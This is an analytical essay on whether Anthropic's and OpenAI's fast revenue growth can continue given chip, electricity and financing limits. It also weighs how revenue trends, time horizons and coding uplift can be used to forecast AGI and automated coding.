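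Anthropic could still move computing power from research to customers. Kahn puts its research computing at $9.7 billion for the half-year, which would make serving customers a fifth of total computing costs. Quarterly figures suggest that the $9.7 billion may already include serving costs, which would raise that share to a quarter. Even if Anthropic stopped all research, it could serve only four to five times as many customers, enough for less than a year and a half of growth at a rate of tripling every year.

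In April, Anthropic said that rapid growth had made its service less reliable at peak hours. A commenter on Larsen's argument had pointed out that if Anthropic grew much faster than its rivals, they could profit by selling it their computing power. By May, xAI had agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

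Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Their computing power can therefore grow faster than the world's supply for a while, as they take a larger share of it. In Epoch AI's example, two companies with a 20% share quadruple their computing power every year while the world's supply triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five years.

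If revenue triples each year, it puts less pressure on the supply of computing power. If the world's computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and revenue per chip stays the same, the two companies' share of it has to grow by a factor of 1.2 each year. Starting from 20%, their share would be a little under half by mid-2031, when revenue would reach $20 trillion.

Paying for that much computing power would be much harder. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so buying 2.5 times as much computing power each year requires spending about 1.9 times as much. At that rate, worldwide AI investment, already close to $1 trillion in 2026, would reach about $7 trillion in 2029 and $14 trillion in 2030. The 2030 figure is 11% of today's world GDP, whereas British railway investment peaked at 7% of Britain's GDP.

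Anthropic's capacity plans suggest slower growth. According to Parekh, its data center capacity will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2026 to 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. If each gigawatt keeps providing a third more computing power each year, total computing power will grow about 2.5-fold in 2027 and 2.1-fold in 2028. Tripling revenue in 2028 would require 1.4 times as much revenue per unit of computing power, and tenfold growth would require nearly five times as much.

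More valuable work could make up the difference. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. If all of them worked around the clock for paying customers, each would need to earn $13 to $69 an hour to bring in a total of $20 trillion a year, or $3 to $14 an hour for $4 trillion. The median US software developer earns about $63 an hour. There could therefore be enough chips for very high revenue by the end of 2027, if agents could do work worth that much and competition didn't push the price of that work far below its value.

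### Chip factories and electricity

Greenblatt guessed that chipmakers would run out of capacity around 2029, and a simple calculation gives a similar date. Suppose AI chips used 5% to 10% of the capacity of the most advanced chip factories in mid-2025, and the computing power from each silicon wafer grows 30% a year. For total computing power to grow 2.5 times a year, the number of wafers used for AI has to grow about 1.9 times a year. At that rate, AI chips would use all of the 2025 capacity in early 2029 if they started at 10%, or in early 2030 if they started at 5%. New factories would push these dates back.

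Other parts of the supply chain have run short sooner. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in 2025 the main limits on AI chip production were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit. Memory now makes up 63% of an AI chip's component costs, up from 52% in early 2024.

Chip factories are cheap compared with the revenue their chips bring in. TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that about $6 billion of depreciation on its factories would support $200 billion of Nvidia revenue in 2025. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. So money alone is unlikely to limit factory construction. But factories take years to build, and chipmakers must commit to them before they know whether demand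 will last.

Supply has also grown faster than expected. Shipments of Google's AI chips by its supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, which is more than OpenAI's entire stock at the end of 2025.

Electricity seems less likely to be the first limit. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, roughly as much as New York state uses, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $12 billion a year per gigawatt of capacity. If revenue per gigawatt rises by a third each year as chips become more efficient, annual revenue of $4 trillion at the end of 2029 would require about 130 gigawatts, more than a quarter of average US electricity use.

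In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, discusses processors, memory and power as the main constraints. According to a summary of the interview, *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, he thinks the United States can add about 20 gigawatts a year without great difficulty, and that processors and memory will be the bottleneck by 2030. Going from 10 gigawatts to 130 in three years would mean adding 40 gigawatts a year, about twice that amount, so at least some of the data centers would probably have to be in other countries.

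If revenue tripled each year until the end of 2028 and chip shortages then limited growth to 50% a year, revenue would reach $4 trillion in autumn 2031 instead of at the end of 2029. It would reach $20 trillion in autumn 2035, more than four years later than if it had kept tripling.

### Who pays for the data centers

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front, roughly three times the annual revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic now earn per gigawatt. AI companies therefore can't pay for rapid expansion out of their current income. Anthropic mostly rents, and in the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

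Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind one Anthropic expansion. In the larger part of the deal:

1. Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's chips for five years.
2. A company created for the deal arranged to borrow $34.5 billion from investors to buy the chips.
3. Anthropic's lease payments will repay the investors, who can claim the chips if it stops paying.
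4. Broadcom agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt.

Investors charged 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom backed and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it did not back, which also ranked behind the rest for repayment. So they were willing to take some risk on Anthropic alone, but at a higher rate. Lenders arranged much of the financing before Anthropic's revenue surged, so Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power.

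By contrast, The Information concludes that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. It cites estimates that data centers could need 156 gigawatts by 2030 and cost nearly $7 trillion in total. Both views can be right if lenders can finance the next few years of growth but not several more doublings. The largest cloud companies have less spare cash to fund this growth than before. Epoch AI projected that their combined capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

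### Anthropic's commitments

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes. About $70.7 billion is due within a year and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with most of the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Some contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes a minimum amount even if it uses less.

The near-term computing payments are consistent with continued rapid growth. If Anthropic earns $1.70 to $2.08 in revenue per dollar spent on computing, as in its last two reported quarters, $70.7 billion of computing would support $120 billion to $147 billion of revenue over the year. To earn that much, Anthropic's revenue run rate would have to grow from $71 billion by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7 over the year.

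The later commitments are small by comparison, averaging about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. At the same ratios, that is enough for revenue of $200 billion to $245 billion. If Anthropic's revenue tripled every year, it would pass that range in late 2027. A dollar will buy more computing power by then, but Anthropic would still have to sign much larger contracts to keep tripling its revenue.

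### The investment loop

Revenue pays for the computing power behind better models, which bring in more revenue, a cycle that You and Bye call the compute feedback loop. Lenders and chipmakers also commit money to this cycle based on the revenue they expect in later years.

A company has to order computing power before it knows how much it will sell. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said small changes in weekly or monthly growth compound into a very wide range of outcomes within one to two years, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO reveals the compute gamble that could sink any AI company* (2026).

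Suppose a company with $100 billion of revenue expects to triple it and orders $150 billion of computing for the next year, half of its expected revenue. If it can't cancel the order, the share of revenue it spends on computing will depend on how much revenue grows.

| Actual growth factor | Revenue | Computing costs as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $300 billion | 50% |
| 2.4 | $240 billion | 63% |
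| 2 | $200 billion | 75% |
| 1.5 | $150 billion | 100% |
| 1 | $100 billion | 150% |

Even 50% growth, which would be excellent for almost any other large company, would leave nothing for staff or other costs. The company would then have to raise money on worse terms or order less computing power for later years. With less computing power for research, its models would improve more slowly, which could reduce revenue growth further. Data center builders would buy fewer chips, and chipmakers would delay new factories, so the effects could last for years after demand recovered.

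OpenAI is already exposed to this risk. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned computing spending for 2026 at about $50 billion. That is more than its revenue for the year, because its run rate reached $50 billion only at the end of September and then stayed flat. Kahn reports that Anthropic is trying to reduce its exposure by offering customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts they can't cancel.

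A company with too much computing power could rent it to a rival, as xAI did, but this would bring in much less if the whole industry slowed. Broadcom and Google might also have to cover Anthropic's missed payments just as their own AI sales were falling. Cheap chips would then let the remaining AI companies lower their prices and perhaps win new customers. But they would have only a few years to benefit, because AI chips become outdated much faster than the railways that outlasted Britain's investment boom.

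## What revenue growth can show about the arrival of powerful AI

Even if chips and investment let AI revenue keep growing, a forecaster who wants a date for powerful AI must still connect revenue to what AI can do. In early 2026 Thomas Larsen made that connection in a short argument:

1. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for three years, to about $10 billion at the end of 2025, and may keep growing at that rate.
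2. When artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, the leading AI company will earn between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year.
3. On the current trend, Anthropic will reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028, so AGI will arrive between those dates.

Larsen used "AGI" to mean the point at which losing the AI systems would slow AI research more than losing the human researchers would. He didn't think the exact definition mattered much.

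He trusted the revenue range more than almost any other way of dating AGI, because revenue reflects what AI does in the real world. It is much harder to say which benchmark score, or how much training computation, corresponds to AGI. He was less sure about the growth rate. He thought growth would probably slow, but he didn't know when, and he could imagine it continuing until AGI.

### Anthropic's growth since then

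The table combines figures from InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* with Anthropic's later run rates.

| Period | Run rate at the start | Run rate at the end | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $87 million | $1 billion | 11.5 |
| 2025 | $1 billion | $9 billion | 9 |
| January to July 2026 | $9 billion | $65 billion | 30 |
| August to October 2026 | $65 billion | $81 billion | 2.4 |

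InterCapital also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026. He must have meant an annual rate, since revenue that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year.

Anthropic was nearly 90% above its tenfold trend at the end of July but only about a third above it three months later. To finish 2026 with tenfold growth, it needs a run rate of $90 billion, 11% more than in October. So 2026 as a whole will probably fit Larsen's trend, even though recent growth has been much slower.

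The next table starts from $81 billion at the end of October and shows when Anthropic would pass three points in Larsen's range.

| Annual growth factor | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | December 2026 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| 5 | December 2026 | May 2028 | October 2029 |
| 3 | January 2027 | February 2029 | March 2031 |
| 2.4 | January 2027 | September 2029 | spring 2032 |

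Slower revenue growth makes Larsen's forecast both later and less precise. His range spans two years if revenue grows tenfold a year, and more than four years if it triples each year.

Tenfold growth would also put Anthropic far ahead of OpenAI. One commenter calculated that if both companies kept to their trends, Anthropic would earn $10 trillion at the end of 2028 and OpenAI about $800 billion. Such a large gap is hard to believe because customers have been moving their spending between the two companies within months.

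Investors don't seem to expect it either. The price range in Anthropic's November filing valued the company at $916 billion to $1.02 trillion, according to Ehsan. If Anthropic had revenue of $10 trillion a year, kept 10% as profit, and was valued at 20 times its profit, it would be worth $20 trillion. A price of $1 trillion then implies that investors see at most about a 5% chance of this outcome, even if they expect the shares to be worthless otherwise. The estimate is rough, and assuming a 5% profit margin would double it to 10%.

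Commenters on Larsen's argument disagreed about what markets imply. One thought they were a sign of AGI. Another replied that they suggest only that AI will become very important economically, and that long-term bond yields show no sign of a transformation. Yields should rise if people expect to be much richer soon, because they would have less reason to save.

### The limits of the revenue range

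Larsen set his lower limit at $100 billion because he thought AGI was unlikely in 2026, so the range already reflects his judgment about the date rather than evidence about revenue. Anthropic's revenue is now close to $100 billion, and AGI in his sense has probably not arrived. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI makes AI research labor about 1.7 times as productive, whereas losing all the human researchers would probably halt most of the work.

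For the upper limit, he reasoned that if one company earned about 10% of world GDP, the whole AI industry would earn 50% to 100%, which would probably require AGI. This assumes the leading company has at most a fifth of the market, but Anthropic probably had about 30% in June 2026. If Anthropic earned $10 trillion at that share, the industry would earn about $33 trillion, or a little over a quarter of today's world GDP. This is still more than the $20 trillion employers pay for remote work, so $10 trillion remains a reasonable upper limit.

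A forecaster who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive during each doubling of revenue within the range would put the median at $1 trillion. Anthropic would reach that level in December 2027 if its revenue grows tenfold a year, or in February 2029 if it triples each year.

### The charge of circularity

One commenter compared Larsen's argument to a forecast about a puppy. The puppy has doubled in size in a few weeks, so it will soon be bigger than Clifford, the giant red dog from children's books. Only a mutant could grow that big, so the puppy must be a mutant. Similarly, if Anthropic can earn $10 trillion only by building AGI, anyone who forecasts that revenue has already assumed AGI.

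This is correct as a point about probability. If earning $10 trillion by the end of 2028 requires AGI by then, the revenue can't be more likely than AGI. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance by that date must give the revenue a chance of 5% or less, and so will expect the trend to break before revenue reaches that level.

Larsen's defenders replied that we know puppies stop growing, whereas AI could in principle do all the work that people do. One of them also restated the argument without mentioning AGI, saying that at its current growth rate, Claude will take over huge parts of the economy within a few years. In this version, revenue growth measures how fast AI is improving. The commenter who raised the objection accepted the restatement.

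The evidence is then the revenue that Anthropic has already earned, and its strength depends on how much more likely that growth was if AGI is near:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observed growth if AGI is near / chance if AGI is distant)

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If the observed revenue growth was three times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't, the odds rise to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. If it was only one and a half times as likely, the chance rises to 27%.

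Anthropic's revenue growth is probably only modest evidence that AGI is near, because coding agents could have brought in this much revenue even if AI were about to stall on other kinds of work. The growth is a good reason to expect AGI somewhat sooner, but it can't outweigh strong evidence that AGI is far away.

Revenue forecasts avoid the circularity when they stop at a level that doesn't require AGI. For example, few people think Anthropic would need AGI to earn $300 billion a year, so whether the company reaches that level in 2027 is a fair test of how quickly AI is becoming useful.

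### Could a company earn $10 trillion without AGI?

One defender of Larsen's argument reasoned that Anthropic could earn $10 trillion only by selling Claude to almost every industry. If Claude still lacked an important human ability, it couldn't do the jobs that require that ability.

Other commenters thought AI could earn $10 trillion while still having large gaps in its abilities. People might still do most skilled manual work. AI might outperform nearly all engineers, doctors and lawyers but remain poor at AI research. Systems only slightly better than today's might also earn that much after another decade of spreading through the economy.

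The defender agreed about the last possibility and proposed limiting the argument to the next two years or so. If a company reached $10 trillion by 2029, it would not have had time to build all the necessary products and transform every industry with slightly better models. It would more likely have AI that could directly replace human professionals.

This makes the speed of growth more informative than the level of revenue. If Anthropic's revenue grows tenfold each year, it would reach $10 trillion in about two years. If it triples each year, it would take more than four, which gives existing AI abilities much longer to spread. Slower growth therefore weakens Larsen's argument, because it delays the $10 trillion in revenue and makes that revenue weaker evidence of AGI.

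Another commenter asked whether tractors would count as AGI for people in the Middle Ages. Most medieval people farmed, and machines now do most of that work in rich countries, but a tractor can do very little else. AI could likewise take over much of today's work without being general, while people moved into jobs it couldn't do.

### Could AGI arrive without high revenue?

The same defender thought a company with AGI would quickly reach $1 trillion in revenue, then $10 trillion and $100 trillion. That seems likely if the company sells its best system widely, but it might use the system for its own research first. Anthropic began using its Mythos Preview model internally on 24 February 2026 and released it on 7 April, according to the AI Futures Project.

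A six-week delay hardly matters for a revenue forecast, but future delays could be longer. A company can use the same chips to serve customers or to run AI researchers, and running AI researchers becomes more attractive as AI gets better at research. If Anthropic moved computing power from customers to research, its revenue could stagnate just as its models were improving fastest.

Competition could also keep revenue too low to give any warning of AGI. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update pointed out that if several companies have equally good models, they could push prices down however capable the models become.

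Another reader worried about the opposite error, that revenue could keep rising without any progress in capability, because much of this year's AI revenue comes from trial projects and from deals in which suppliers finance their customers. Anthropic's accounts don't fit this argument well. Its existing business customers spend about nine times as much as a year ago, which is a lot for trials. Supplier financing also seems to pay mainly for Anthropic's own computing power, not for its customers' purchases.

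### The dispute over the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project had debated revenue extrapolation before Larsen made his argument. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes it as "nonzero evidence", and Kokotajlo used the extrapolated date, the early 2030s, to check the group's main model. A reader asked why he didn't trust the extrapolation more than the model. The reader argued that revenue is harder to manipulate than benchmark scores and has a clearer threshold, since AGI should arrive when AI revenue is about as large as GDP.

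Eli Lifland, a member of the group, objected that forecasters get different dates from OpenAI's revenue and Nvidia's, so they have to decide which to extrapolate. He also saw no good reason to assume a constant growth rate, because start-ups' growth usually slows as they get larger.

A forecaster could use other fast-growing start-ups to estimate how AI companies' revenue growth will slow. But Lifland pointed out that this method would imply AGI never arrives, because no start-up has grown as large as the world economy. The alternative is to forecast AI capabilities and infer revenue from them, but then revenue no longer provides an independent estimate of when AGI will arrive.

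Kokotajlo largely agreed with Lifland, but he didn't think revenue was much worse than the time horizons behind the main model. A time horizon is the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans. He said he would ideally use a weighted mix of the two.

Forecasts based on time horizons also require a guess about the shape of the curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that one of the AI Futures model's 33 parameters, which determines whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Revenue forecasts are about as sensitive to the slowdown per doubling. Raising it from zero to 30% moves the date when revenue reaches $20 trillion from 2031 to 2048.

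The two methods are a useful check on each other because their largest uncertainties differ. But each can produce such a wide range of dates that they could easily agree by chance.

The AI Futures group also suggests a rule of thumb for time horizons: expect a trend to continue for about as long as it already has. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has at least tripled every year for about three years. Applying the rule to revenue would justify extending the trend to late 2029, when annual tripling would bring their combined revenue to $3.5 trillion. The rule gives little support for extending the trend to $100 trillion.

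Another participant in the discussion proposed watching for fast growth at unusually high revenue, such as more than doubling every year at $100 billion. Most companies don't keep dramatically improving their products after an early success. If AI companies kept growing this quickly, it would suggest that better models were repeatedly producing new successful products. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passed $100 billion by August and has since grown at a rate of about 2.4 times per year, which meets the standard, but only over about three months.

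### Linking revenue to automated coding

In August 2026 the group found a way to use revenue without assuming that it grows at a constant rate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses it to help forecast the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The method has four steps:

1. Compare the leading company's past revenue with the capability of AI models. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capabilities index.
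2. Guess how much the company will earn when the automated coder arrives.
3. Work out the capability level that corresponds to that revenue.
4. Use the main model to forecast when AI will reach that level, allowing for growth in computing power and for AI's help with research.

If capability rises by a constant p points a year, the waiting time is

T = (15 / p) × log₁₀(S / R).

Suppose the automated coder arrives when Anthropic's run rate reaches $1 trillion, about 12 times its October level. Capability would have to rise by about 16 points. That would take 13 months at the recent pace of 15 points a year, 20 months at 10 points a year, or less than seven months at 30.

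The method can therefore account for a shortage of chips or a burst of automated research, but it attributes all past revenue growth to better models. By the estimates above, Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on serving customers rose about sixfold in a year. If some of that increase came from a one-time rise in profit margins, future improvements in capability will bring in less revenue than past ones did. The group acknowledges that the method leaves out margins, which is partly why the group assumes slower growth.

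The AI Futures Project's update combines revenue with time horizons and a third method, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August and would be 20 when the automated coder arrived. He also estimated that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. In the full model, AI also speeds up its own development, and a reader of the update quotes Kokotajlo's median from that version of the uplift method as October 2027.

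The forecasters give coding uplift the most weight because they are less uncertain about how much uplift full automation would require than about how much revenue it would bring. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking because he had chosen the inputs without calculating the results. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose inputs for all three methods and admit they may have unconsciously favored their existing views. The methods also share a forecast of how quickly capability will rise, and differ mainly in their estimates of how much capability an automated coder needs.

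In a discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters suggested watching a sign tied more closely to coding, namely whether AI coding revenue was about to exceed the combined income of all software engineers. That revenue is an estimated $65 billion, still far below the roughly $1.5 trillion that developers earn worldwide. The sign could appear too late, or never, if automated coding costs much less than programmers' wages.

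### Why automated AI research divides forecasters

How much forecasters trust revenue depends partly on whether they think AI can greatly speed up its own development before it transforms the rest of the economy. Erdil doubts that it can, and thinks revenue is probably the most reliable trend to extrapolate. No benchmark measures whether AI can do all remote work. Erdil thinks people who expect AGI within a few years are usually extrapolating from how impressive the models seem, which doesn't show how close the models are to doing every remote job.

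Erdil expects automating AI research to be about as hard as automating remote work in general. If he is right, any large acceleration would come only after AI had taken over much of the economy. Customers would already be paying for the work AI does by then, so revenue would give some warning.

He also thinks researchers understand progress in AI software poorly. Many important improvements seem to work only in large models, and finding them takes large experiments. Software progress could therefore slow sharply if computing power stopped growing, no matter how many AI researchers were available. But he calls his arguments "not very strong" and thinks a software-driven explosion is about as likely as not if they are wrong.

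Kokotajlo expects the opposite order, with AI first automating coding and research inside a few companies, then improving very quickly while most of the economy is still adopting earlier models. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's August update quotes November 2028 as his median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue keeps tripling every year, it will be about $1.2 trillion by then, or 1% of today's world GDP. If such AI arrived on that date, a forecaster who waited for revenue to match world GDP at that growth rate would be more than four years late.

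This explains why Erdil gives revenue more weight than Kokotajlo does, even though Kokotajlo expects AI to have a large economic impact much sooner. Kokotajlo considers revenue useful evidence about the current pace of progress, but thinks it might not show the start of an intelligence explosion.

Recent evidence favors Kokotajlo's order of events. In November, when the two companies' revenue was only about 0.1% of world GDP, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before.

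A twofold speedup is still far from the tenfold speedup Erdil considered unlikely. Anthropic's computing power was also growing rapidly, so the speedup doesn't show that AI researchers could sustain faster progress without more chips. According to Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, progress could also be slow to take off, even with millions of automated researchers, because only so much research can happen in parallel. For example, one experiment may have to finish before researchers know what to try next. If such delays lasted for years, companies would have time to sell the improved models, and revenue could still reveal the acceleration before it was complete.
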